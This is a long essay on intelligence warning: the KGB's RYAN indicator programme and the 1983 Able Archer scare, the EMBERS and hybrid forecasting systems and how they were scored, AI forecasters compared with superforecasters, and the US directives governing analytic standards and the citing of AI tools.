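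In February 1983 the KGB's London station received a standing order with twenty tasks. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of East German and KGB documents with commentary, describes several of them. Officers were to find possible evacuation sites, check blood bank supplies, and watch the heads of churches and banks. The Nuclear Museum adds that they had to monitor the price of blood at donor centres, although British donors were not paid.

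By 1986 the list had grown to 292 indicators, including unusually full car parks at the White House, the distribution of protective suits to troops, the mass slaughter of livestock and the closure of museums to evacuate artefacts. Nate Jones, a specialist in nuclear history, thinks the full catalogue makes the programme look more rational than earlier accounts did. For example, the watchers had discovered the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, is more critical, pointing out that some indicators, such as the slaughter of cattle, were copied from the Warsaw Pact's own preparations for war, and that the whole approach suited an age when armies needed weeks to mobilise.

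The London station had to report every two weeks, even if it had nothing new. According to the Board, none of the station's political officers working on the requirement believed that an attack was near. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong, but they went on sending whatever they could find. They felt that the station might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy headquarters.

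The Board gives several examples from the spring of 1984:

- The station chief ordered a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The station had taken the story from a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance".
- A junior officer heard a BBC report on cruise missiles and sent Moscow a second urgent message.
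- Officers reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list. Headquarters praised this report as especially interesting.

KGB stations usually left specific sources out of their reports, so a reader in Moscow might reasonably have thought that the information in the Greenham Common cable came from an agent at the base, even though it was on sale at newsagents in London.

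### Why matching reports were not corroboration

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, called the result a "vicious circle". Headquarters feared an attack and asked officers for signs of one. When they sent some, headquarters became more alarmed and asked for more. The Board similarly described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which selective reports without context seemed to corroborate what headquarters already feared.

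A long list of indicators can easily produce alarming reports. If each of the 292 indicators had a 2% chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight for reasons unrelated to war, about six would appear every fortnight on average. If they occurred independently, a fortnight with none would come about once in fourteen years, so an officer who looked hard enough would nearly always have something to report.

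Now suppose that headquarters starts with a 1% estimate that the West is preparing to attack, and believes that each sign is three times as likely to appear if it is. Five reports of different signs arrive. If an analyst treats them as independent, she multiplies the odds by three five times:

1/99 × 3⁵ = 243/99, or a 71% chance

But if officers under orders to find signs would have sent five reports whether or not the West was preparing to attack, the reports are no evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 1%. Each report may be true (there really was a blood drive), and checking its accuracy would not have exposed the mistake. The analyst needed to know how often such things happened in ordinary months, and how many other signs her officers had looked for and not found.

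The order to report even when nothing had happened was one of the programme's better ideas, and could have supplied some of this information. But the London residency often failed to send its fortnightly reports, and Moscow had to keep reminding it. Given what headquarters praised, an ambitious officer would have preferred to report signs of an attack than to report that nothing had happened.

Adding more intelligence services would not have solved the problem if they all worked from one list. Czechoslovak officers collected for the programme, and Moscow called their reporting on the US emergency management agency "priceless". When the East Germans drew up their own catalogue, the KGB insisted on "strict conformity" with its template. If two services reported the same harmless activity because it was on their shared list, their reports would seem to confirm each other, even if the services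 had never communicated.

Some of the people running the programme saw the danger. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a senior KGB officer, told his East German counterparts that the indicators needed revision, and he worried about "the problem of not getting deceived". Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, wrote that somebody had to keep assessing whether developments really amounted to a crisis. Schaefer and colleagues published these exchanges. Fischer, however, found no sign in the documents that either service had ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would count as a warning.

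That seems to contradict the Board's account of 40,000 weighted items. Perhaps RYAN covered two systems: a model that added up economic and military strength, and a catalogue of short-term signs that analysts judged without a formula. Gordievsky also reported a large computer model that assigned numbers and weights to military, economic and psychological factors, though he said it was in the Ministry of Defence. According to the Board, even innocuous items from public sources entered the programme's database, but the released text does not show whether they affected the monthly score.

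### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. That year they tested new release procedures and simulated a move through every stage of alert. Soviet planners had long assumed that a real attack might begin under cover of an exercise, which is how Soviet forces had prepared to enter Czechoslovakia in 1968.

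On 8 or 9 November, according to Gordievsky, Moscow sent an urgent telegram to KGB stations in Western Europe. It wrongly told them that American bases had gone on alert and implied that the countdown to a first strike might be the reason. The Board describes the message as an order to report on the bases' increased alert status and to check for signs of an impending attack. On either account, headquarters was asking its officers for evidence about an alert while telling them that it had already happened. That is a poor way to check a warning, because headquarters has already told an officer who sees a busy gate at an air base how to interpret it. Nobody had published the telegram's text when Schaefer, Jones and Fischer wrote, so the exact wording depends on Gordievsky's memory.

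Soviet forces also reacted, putting aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, suspending most flying from 4 to 10 November and moving some nuclear weapons to their delivery units by helicopter. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, recommended against raising American readiness in response, a step that would have given the KGB's officers a real alert to report. The Board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him about the Soviet fears.

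### How alarmed were Soviet leaders?

American analysts at first dismissed the war scare as mostly propaganda. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought this far too confident. It pointed to secret orders as well as public speeches, and to measures too disruptive to be only for show, such as keeping military trucks away from the harvest. An in-house study published by the CIA (1997) also judged that genuine fear explained the scare better than propaganda did. Some popular accounts go much further. The Nation's *Standing on the Brink*, a review of a book by Taylor Downing, puts the danger of accidental war that November higher than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis.

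Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, uses archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that RYAN was still a research project in November 1983. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about it had not yet been made. Officials were still arguing over the indicators, and many distrusted the computing. One senior party official noted that American computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet attacks, and thought Soviet machines deserved the same suspicion. Miles also observes that Soviet leaders don't mention Able Archer in their memoirs, and that the claim linking RYAN to the exercise comes from Gordievsky.

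Andropov's private remarks suggest that he was less certain of an attack than his programme implied. In July 1981, two months after launching it, he told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted enough superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting, but added, "Maybe I am wrong." If he believed this, he could sensibly have ordered a search for signs of attack without expecting to find any.

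In *Article Review 1024*, Torigian (2021) finds Miles persuasive and warns against using American archives to establish what Soviet leaders thought. He suggests that the Petrov alarm may reveal more about how stable the nuclear balance was. Fischer, who wrote the CIA's 1997 study, has also moderated his view, later admitting that he and other commentators had been "mesmerized" by the tone of the KGB cables and Gordievsky's accounts.

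Miles makes a good case against a near-war in November 1983, but an unfinished system can still frighten people. The London station had its orders by February 1983, regardless of how far the computer work in Moscow had progressed. The KGB's archives also remain largely closed, so the absence of evidence in the available documents is less conclusive than it would be if historians could read everything. The disagreement is also narrower than it sometimes sounds. The Board itself wrote that the depth of Soviet concern over Able Archer was "difficult to gauge", and that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet leaders both feared the United States and used the fear as propaganda, which is probably right.

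How much the model contributed is harder to establish. The copy of the CIA study published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation describes an early 1981 KGB estimate, prepared with a computer program, that the Soviet Union was in effect losing. Andropov launched the collection effort a few months later, so the program's results could have encouraged him. But he and his colleagues could see the American military build-up without a computer, and may simply have liked the model because its results matched their own view. In 1988 US analysts thought it possible that the results had added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. In 1990 the Board still described the model's influence on the Politburo as "not clear".

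The attack did not come, and by early 1985 KGB officers had largely stopped taking the threat seriously. The Board thought the absence of an attack was probably the most important reason the Politburo changed its mind. The reporting continued, and a KGB summary from 1987 calmly described that year's Able Archer as an exercise in which NATO "simulated" the move from peace to war. Historians have not found the equivalent summary for November 1983, which might show whether anyone in Moscow was as calm about the exercise then.

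## Forecasts of unrest and conflict scored against events

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has paid for forecasting systems that must name an event and a date, unlike the KGB's model. It has had independent evaluators compare the forecasts with what happened. This verification comes too late to stop anyone acting on a bad warning, but it shows how often a system has been right, which an analyst needs to know before deciding how far to trust the next warning.

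### How EMBERS produced a warning

EMBERS, built by a team centred on Virginia Tech, forecast civil unrest in ten Latin American countries. It began in November 2012 and was soon emailing about forty warnings a day to IARPA and to MITRE, the non-profit that scored them. No one reviewed the warnings before they went out.

As Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, explain, five models worked from different public data:

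- The planned-protest model searched news, blogs, Facebook and Twitter for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. It used a tweet only if people had retweeted it at least 20 times.
- The volume model combined daily counts of protest-related words with exchange rates, databases of political events and the number of people using Tor, a tool for browsing anonymously.
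- The query-expansion model started from a few words such as "protest" and "march", then added words that often appeared with them on Twitter.
- The cascade model measured how a topic spread from one Twitter user to that user's followers.
- The baseline model used no current news. It repeated any combination of place, reason, group and weekday that had come up at least twice in the past three months.

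Unlike the KGB's catalogue, the query-expansion model could pick up signs that nobody had thought of in advance. In 2014 it picked up Venezuelan protests over a toilet paper shortage, which few people would have listed as an indicator.

Each warning gave a date, a city, the section of the population that would protest, the reason, whether to expect violence, and a probability. One warning predicted that business people in Caracas would hold a violent protest over economic policy on 18 February 2014.

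Some of this detail could come from past protests instead of current evidence. If a model had not identified who would protest, the software filled in a group based on how often each had protested before. It could also move an improbable warning to a nearby city where such protests were more common. These changes probably improved the scores, but a warning could then name a city that appeared nowhere in the evidence.

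An analyst could discover this from the audit trail, a stored record of the messages and processing steps behind each warning. A web page showed which model had produced the warning and highlighted the relevant passages in its sources, so an analyst could check both the data and the reasoning before the event. Later the software also wrote a summary in English, but an analyst might still want to check the sources. The summary of the Caracas warning, reproduced in *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016), dates one of President Maduro's accusations to December 2014, ten months after the protest that the accusation is supposed to help explain.

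### Scoring the warnings

MITRE's analysts compiled a monthly list of protests from newspapers, recording the same details that the warnings contained. The EMBERS team had no part in this, so it could not decide which of its own warnings had come true. However, a correct forecast of a protest that no newspaper covered would count as a false alarm.

The two standard measures are precision, the share of warnings that match an event, and recall, the share of events that match a warning. The hypothetical system that flagged districts for insurgent attacks had a precision of about 25% and a recall of 80%. The EMBERS evaluation allowed a match if the warning and the event were in the same country and their dates were within a week of each other. Each warning could match only one event. A stricter version also required the two places to be within 300 kilometres of each other.

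A quality score from 0 to 4 then measured how closely a matched warning fitted its event, with up to one point each for date, place, reason and population. The date score was

1 − (days of error)/7

and the simpler of two methods for scoring place gave a third of a point each for the right country, state and city. Suppose EMBERS forecast that factory workers would protest over wages in São Paulo on the 10th, and teachers protested over wages in Campinas, in the same state, on the 12th. The warning would earn 0.71 for the date, 0.67 for the place, 1 for the reason and 0 for the population, or 2.38 in all. That sounds respectable for a warning with the wrong day, the wrong city and the wrong people.

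Muthiah and colleagues give the results at three stages of the program:

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lead time (days) | 3.89 | 7.54 | 9.76 | 7 |
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

EMBERS beat its final targets for lead time and precision, narrowly missed the one for recall, and missed the quality target at all three stages. Even a quality score of 3.4 is about what a warning would get if it had the right people and reason but was two days off and named another city in the same state. That might be accurate enough for a diplomat following a country's politics, but not for someone deciding which embassy to close.

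Lead times can also overstate how early the warnings came, because the evaluators counted the days to the newspaper report rather than to the protest. If people protested on Monday and a newspaper reported it on Wednesday, a warning sent on Tuesday could count as a forecast with a day's lead. The average lead time of nearly ten days suggests that most warnings came before the protest, but it doesn't show how many came after.

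Precision was high largely because protests were so common, with hundreds every month across the ten countries. In a country with daily protests, a system that sent the right number of warnings for randomly chosen cities could have matched nearly all of them to events under the looser rule. In a fairer test, Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared EMBERS with a baseline model that extrapolated only from the rate of protests over the previous three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher on quality under the looser rule and 1.0 higher under the stricter one. In one month's results, the baseline model's average quality was 3.0, and none of the four models that used current data scored higher. EMBERS had its clearest advantage in months with unusually large uprisings, while extrapolation did about as well in quiet months.

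Muthiah and colleagues report that analysts in several parts of the US government used EMBERS in two ways. Some wanted as many warnings as possible and filtered them by their usual methods. Others were studying one country or question and wanted only the warnings most likely to be right. The team therefore added a predicted quality score for each warning and let users set the minimum score. Raising the minimum improved the quality of the warnings but lowered recall, meaning that more protests were missed.

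### What EMBERS missed

In June 2013 a rise in Brazilian bus fares from 3 reais to 3.20 set off protests that eventually involved millions of people. The 2014 paper on EMBERS counts this as a success because the system's warnings rose and fell with the number of protests, but the 2016 paper lists the onset among its misses. About 68% of the alerts in this period came from the planned-protest model, which depended on people publicly announcing protests in advance. EMBERS could forecast how the movement would spread once it had organisers, but a government would have most wanted a warning before then.

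In March 2015 about a million Brazilians protested against President Rousseff, and EMBERS failed to forecast the sudden growth in the number of protests. The team later traced the failure to a software update. They had replaced the component that read dates with one that did not support Portuguese, so the developers translated its Spanish rules. The translated rules worked badly, and the planned-protest model, which needed a date for every forecast, lost much of its recall in Brazil. An analyst who carefully checked every warning from Brazil could easily have missed the fault, because the warnings that did arrive may have been sound.

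The third miss was in Mexico. On 1 December 2014, people in many cities demanded that President Peña Nieto resign over the disappearance of 43 students. EMBERS had forecast a nationwide event for that day, but not its size or the individual cities. The team later found that Twitter users had been writing the date as "#1Dmx", which the software could not read. The protesters had picked the date because it was the anniversary of the president's inauguration. Someone who followed Mexican politics might well have spotted both clues, so a human check would have been more likely to catch this miss than the others.

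### The Brier score

Precision and recall leave out the probability. A system that gives a protest a 95% chance and one that gives it a 55% chance get equal credit if both send a warning and the protest happens. The Brier score measures the probability itself. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

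(p − o)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose she gives a protest an 80% chance in one city, 30% in a second and 10% in a third, and only the first city has one. Her score is

(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1²) / 3 = 0.047

If only the third city has a protest, her score is

(0.8² + 0.3² + 0.9²) / 3 = 0.513

Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25 (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025), so she would have scored better in the second case by answering 50%.

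Lower Brier scores are better, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes a protest is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain it will happen.

Published Brier scores are easy to misread because evaluators use different versions. The EMBERS team subtracted the Brier score from 1, so its probability score of 0.88 at month 36 was good. Other evaluators sum the squared errors for every possible answer, including "no", which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question and makes 2 the worst possible result.

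### Combining people with models

EMBERS produced its forecasts without people. IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested whether people and models would do better together. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) describe the competition's second trial, which ran from April to November 2019, in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*. They are reporting on their own entry, SAGE, but independent evaluators ran the competition.

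The trial had 398 questions, on subjects including battle deaths, disease outbreaks, oil prices and the price of petrol in Nairobi. The 1,085 forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so they were not intelligence analysts. The evaluators ran a control group on a separate platform, and the SAGE team randomly divided its participants into three groups.

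| Group | People | Help with the questions |
|---|---:|---|
| Control | 538 | No charts or model forecasts |
| Data | 190 | News and historical charts |
| Model | 158 | The same, plus a model's forecast |
| Adjustable model | 199 | The same, plus controls for changing the model |

Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the questions. Most of the models were simple ones that predicted a series of numbers from its past values. The rules did not let teams tune a model by hand for a particular question. New data sources sometimes arrived only a couple of hours before people saw the questions that relied on them.

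On the scale from 0 to 2, SAGE's best official method scored 0.3065 and the control group's best scored 0.3398. SAGE's score was about 10% better, but much of the improvement did not come from the models. Its best method used both groups' forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people. The team later found that a better way of averaging the control group's own forecasts would have closed 31% of the gap. Adding SAGE's participants raised that to 97%, and adding the models' forecasts directly closed the rest.

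This understates the models' contribution, because many of SAGE's participants had already seen a model's forecast. On questions where the strongest model was available, the combined forecasts of people who had seen model forecasts were 6% better than those of people who had not. Adding the model's own forecast to the average improved the score by another 2–3%. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself. Seeing the model helped only skilled forecasters, and the average participant in the model group did no better than the average one in the control group.

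The models did slightly worse than the best combination of human forecasts, partly because of a few terrible forecasts that the team traced mostly to bad data. Some sources revised their historical figures, and a fault in the team's platform corrupted the series it had built from a database of armed conflict. These errors were hard to find without rebuilding the series from the source by hand. Here, checking the data would have done more good than having an expert weigh the model's conclusion, which may be what agencies have in mind when they plan for a person to check a forecast.

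A reviewer with limited time needs to know which forecasts to check. The SAGE team looked for types of question on which the models reliably did better or worse than people, but found no clear pattern. Near the end of the trial, the team trained a program to identify model forecasts that were clearly worse than giving every answer an equal chance. The program scored 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which might have been enough to filter out some bad forecasts.

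Combining people and models helped because they tended to fail on different questions. The models were also useful when people were scarce. When the team removed forecasters at random, accuracy fell less if the average included a model. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the main advantage of a hybrid system is that the same number of people can handle more questions. For an agency that watches hundreds of districts with a few dozen analysts, that could matter more than a 10% better score.

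### Language models against expert forecasters

SAGE's main models needed a series of numbers to extend, whereas a language model can read the news and answer almost any question that can be put into words. Language models have also improved very quickly at forecasting. In July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* suggested only that the leading models could be as good as the average user of a forecasting website. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recount a disagreement from around the same time over when AI would match the top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver predicted ten to fifteen years. The economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two, and he seems to have been right.

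ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in earlier tournaments. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and software writes the others from databases, including ACLED, which records armed conflict and protests. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that a model released in October 2024 had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.117 (lower is better). A model tested a year later scored 0.102, and superforecasters were still ahead of the best models by 0.017.

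In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems, including ones from xAI and Google DeepMind, had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. Market questions often require a judgment about a one-off event, so they are closer to an intelligence warning than a question about next month's inflation is. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024. The comparison relies on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions, and this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

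Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are being compared with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Another difficulty is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price on market questions. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer on a forecasting forum, calculated that by 11 August none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had clearly beaten that price, after adjusting for the number of forecasters tested. The 527 include Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Matching a good market is still an achievement, but an analyst trying to predict whether a particular brigade is about to move will usually have no market price to start from.

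The forecasting site Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by having professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions each season. It scores a team of the ten best AI systems against a team of ten professional forecasters. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the AI team gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it, so zero is a tie and a negative score favours the professionals.

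| Season | AI team's average score against professionals |
|---|---:|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% lower. In the latest figures, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the remaining gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Adding more systems to the team did not help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

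The summer result does not prove that the two teams are equally good. For the 99 questions that the professionals and the AI team shared in the spring, Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reported a range of plausible scores from −4.87 to 2.37. This range includes a modest advantage for either side.

AI systems have also started to beat the public at forecasting. In September, the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though he now works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

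These scores average over many subjects. Metaculus's questions cover Tesla's deliveries and global temperatures as well as wars and elections, so a system could match the professionals overall and still be worse at forecasting wars. But it would be odd to keep assuming that an experienced analyst's unaided probability is better than a good AI system's, at least on questions that anyone can answer from public sources.

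### What a good average means for one warning

A good average score does little to help an analyst decide whether to believe a single warning of a rare attack. In the hypothetical district where insurgents attack on 2% of days, a forecaster who says "2%" every day, and so never warns of anything, gets a Brier score of 0.0196. Another forecaster, who uses the flagging system and says 24.6% on flagged days and 0.4% on the rest, scores 0.0160. The second forecaster gives useful notice of four attacks in five, yet the two scores differ by less than 0.004, and both are far better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%.

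Quiet days account for most of a system's average score, and almost anyone can forecast those. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts that the sun will rise tomorrow, for whom even a perfect record is unimpressive. A more useful measure is how often attacks followed when the system gave a similar probability in the past. EMBERS did fairly well on this test, since its warnings with higher probabilities matched real protests more often.

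For wars and coups, there may be too few similar cases to tell whether a system's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a system gives a 5% chance of invasion in each of twenty crises, and no invasion follows. The chance of that result would be 36% if the true probability was 5% each time, 82% if it was 1%, and 12% if it was 10%. Twenty crises might take a decade to accumulate, and even then nobody could say with much confidence whether the system had exaggerated the danger or understated it by half.

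Researchers can get more cases by backtesting, which means testing a system on past events, but information about the outcomes may leak into the test. A language model may have learned from articles written after the event, and a search tool meant to return only old pages may return one that somebody has since updated. The choice of questions can also leak information. A researcher who now writes questions about early 2022 will probably ask about a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and is less likely to ask about invasions that people feared that year but that never happened. According to Epoch AI, a research group, ForecastBench avoids these problems by using only questions about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Researchers then have to wait for the answers, which may take a long time for rare events.

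Analysts who rely on a track record also assume that the future will resemble the period in which the system earned it. Benjamin and colleagues warn that models trained on historical data are poorly suited to rare events and to situations where the context has changed. Language models can reason about a new situation in words, which should help, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, observes that they and the best human forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such miss is weak evidence of a flaw, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated misses in the same direction are much stronger evidence. A good average score across all subjects would hide that pattern.

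Adversaries can also change the conditions on purpose. The Mexican protesters defeated the date reader by accident when they used an abbreviation that was convenient on Twitter. A group that wanted surprise could do the same deliberately, or stop announcing its plans in public. It could also create false alarms, since a few dozen fake accounts could have pushed a tweet past the planned-protest model's threshold of 20 retweets. EMBERS was scored mostly on events whose organizers wanted others to turn up. An army preparing a surprise attack wants to hide its plans, so the scores are weak evidence of how the same methods would perform against it.

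Muthiah and colleagues point out that governments can also change the outcome, for example by answering a grievance before anyone protests. Before acting on a warning, officials would like to know what will happen if they reinforce a border and if they don't. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions in about 2025 and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander interviewed in November 2026 thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. To measure this ability properly, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

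## US rules for analytic products and the first reports written by machine

American analysts who include a forecast in a finished report must follow the rules that apply to every analytic product. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issues these rules as numbered directives. The most important is Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), which replaced a 2007 version. According to the Belfer Center (2024), the standards go back to a 2004 law that made ODNI responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was timely, objective and properly argued.

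Directive 203 requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards but does not mention AI. Software does best on timeliness and worst on using all available sources, because a system can use only the data connected to it. EMBERS, for example, worked from public data, so it could not compare a protest announcement with an intercepted telephone call.

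### The nine tradecraft standards

Suppose the hypothetical system that predicts insurgent attacks flags a district this morning, which means there is about a 25% chance of an attack there, and an analyst wants to report this to a commander.

| Standard | What software can supply | What the analyst must add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the quality of sources, data and methods | A list of its data and its past error rates | Whether the data are current, and whether insurgents could have planted them |
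| 2. Express and explain uncertainty | A probability | A standard term for it, and the reasons for doubt |
| 3. Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Little, because one number combines all three | What somebody observed, and what the forecast takes for granted |
| 4. Analyse alternatives | Other explanations, if a language model drafts them | Which evidence would tell them apart |
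| 5. Show relevance and implications | A place and a date | What an attack would mean for the commander's plans |
| 6. Argue clearly and logically | Fluent prose, though perhaps not the real grounds for the number | An argument that the evidence supports |
| 7. Explain changes from earlier judgments | A record of past scores | Whether events changed or only the software |
| 8. Make accurate judgments | A good average over many districts | A judgment about this district, clear enough to score later |
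| 9. Use visuals where they help | Maps and charts | A check that the map does not make a guess look like a sighting |

A good language model with access to the evidence could draft much of the right-hand column too. The analyst would then have to check that text as well as the forecast.

A bare probability does worst at separating information from assumptions. Directive 203 requires a product to state any assumption its argument depends on and to explain what follows if that assumption is wrong. The flag depends on the assumption that attacks still follow the pattern in the system's old data. If the insurgents have changed their tactics, the true chance may be far from 25%, but the system will keep producing numbers that look just as precise.

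Under the directive, alternatives are especially important when an analyst is forecasting trends or when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. Most warnings fit both descriptions. If the system flagged the district because its roads had emptied, the analyst should ask whether a religious festival would empty them too. She should also name indicators that would change her mind, which is difficult if the system found its patterns in thousands of variables and nobody can explain them.

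Having to explain a change in a forecast could help an analyst find a fault in the system. A district's score might jump from 5% to 25% overnight because armed men arrived or because engineers retrained the model. EMBERS lost many of its warnings for Brazil after a software update, and an analyst who had to explain the sudden drop might have found the fault earlier.

Accuracy is the only standard on which a machine may have better evidence than the analyst, since few analysts have thousands of scored forecasts. The directive calls for the likelihood, timing and nature of an event, partly so that others can assess the judgment later. EMBERS met that requirement, but the KGB's index of Soviet power would have failed it because it had no date or probability.

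Agencies enforce the standards mainly by grading products. Each agency must run its own evaluation programme, and ODNI reviews selected subjects or regions each year and reports its findings to Congress. Agency heads must ensure that their products apply the standards, but the directive does not specify who should check each product before release. Grading can show that an agency's forecasts are generally badly sourced, but probably too late to help a commander who has already acted on one.

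### Likelihood and confidence

US analysts must use one of two sets of words to express a probability, while British agencies use a different scale. Four results from the worked example show how the American terms apply.

| Term | Alternative | Probability | Chance of attack in the worked example |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | 2% on an average day |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | 13% after a flag that a second source does not support |
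| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | 25% after a flag alone |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | 66% after a flag that a second source supports |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | |

An attack is about twelve times as likely as usual after a flag, yet the correct term for its probability is still "unlikely". A commander who reads only that word may relax. The directive does not forbid adding numbers, so the analyst could write that an attack is unlikely but that the chance has risen from 2% to 25%. That sentence would also show how good the system would have to be before a flag alone could justify the word "likely".

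Likelihood refers to the event, whereas confidence refers to the basis for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the evidence. An analyst might have high confidence that the chance of attack is about 25% if the system's builders had tested it on years of data from that province, but she should have low confidence in the same figure if they had tested it only in another country. To avoid confusion, Directive 203 forbids giving a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

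In machine output, "confidence" has another meaning. An object detector may give a score of 0.9 to a shape it labels a missile launcher. The score refers to the label, not to what the launcher is doing there, and it means a 90% chance only if someone has checked that labels with that score are right nine times in ten. An analyst who reported the score as "we have high confidence" would be claiming much more than the detector had established. In 1979, the radar that mistook an old rocket body for a missile reported it "with high confidence".

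### Citing software as a source

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires an endnote wherever a specific judgment depends on a source. The note should lead to the most original source an analyst can use. This is a good defence against false corroboration because it would expose a "second source" that only summarised the system's own output. The directive also encourages an overall statement on the sources, including which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other.

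In an urgent case, an agency may issue a report first and reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days. This is sensible because formatting endnotes should not delay a warning. But a reader warned of an attack the next day might not receive the evidence until after the attack.

ODNI added rules for AI in Standard 206-01, signed on 2 December 2024. The standard covers public and commercial information and, according to Federal News Network, replaced a 2017 standard that was not public. MeriTalk reports that it applies to all-source products as well as purely open-source ones. According to a guide by Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source. A report based on a human agent should tell readers what the agent could have known and how reliable he has been, and a report based on a model should likewise describe the model's training data and accuracy.

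Zubic's *ICS 206–01* lists the details to record, including the tool's name, version and settings, the origin of its training data, and performance measures such as precision and recall. The citation should also include where these were measured, because the flagging system's precision would fall sharply in a district with fewer attacks.

The standard's example of how to cite a generative tool, reproduced in Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, is less reassuring. It names the platform and quotes a prompt asking for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. This tells the reader what the analyst asked for, but not whether the articles exist or support the text. Someone still has to open the articles to check, and an analyst who had done so could usually cite them directly.

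A prompt is also a poor substitute for a full record. Pangea Research points out that the same model can produce different results with other settings or instructions, so a reader who tries the prompt a month later may get another answer. Directive 206 requires agencies to keep a record of short-lived sources for at least a year and gives a chat transcript as an example. ODNI presumably had conversations between people in mind when it wrote this in 2015, but the rule also suits conversations with a language model well.

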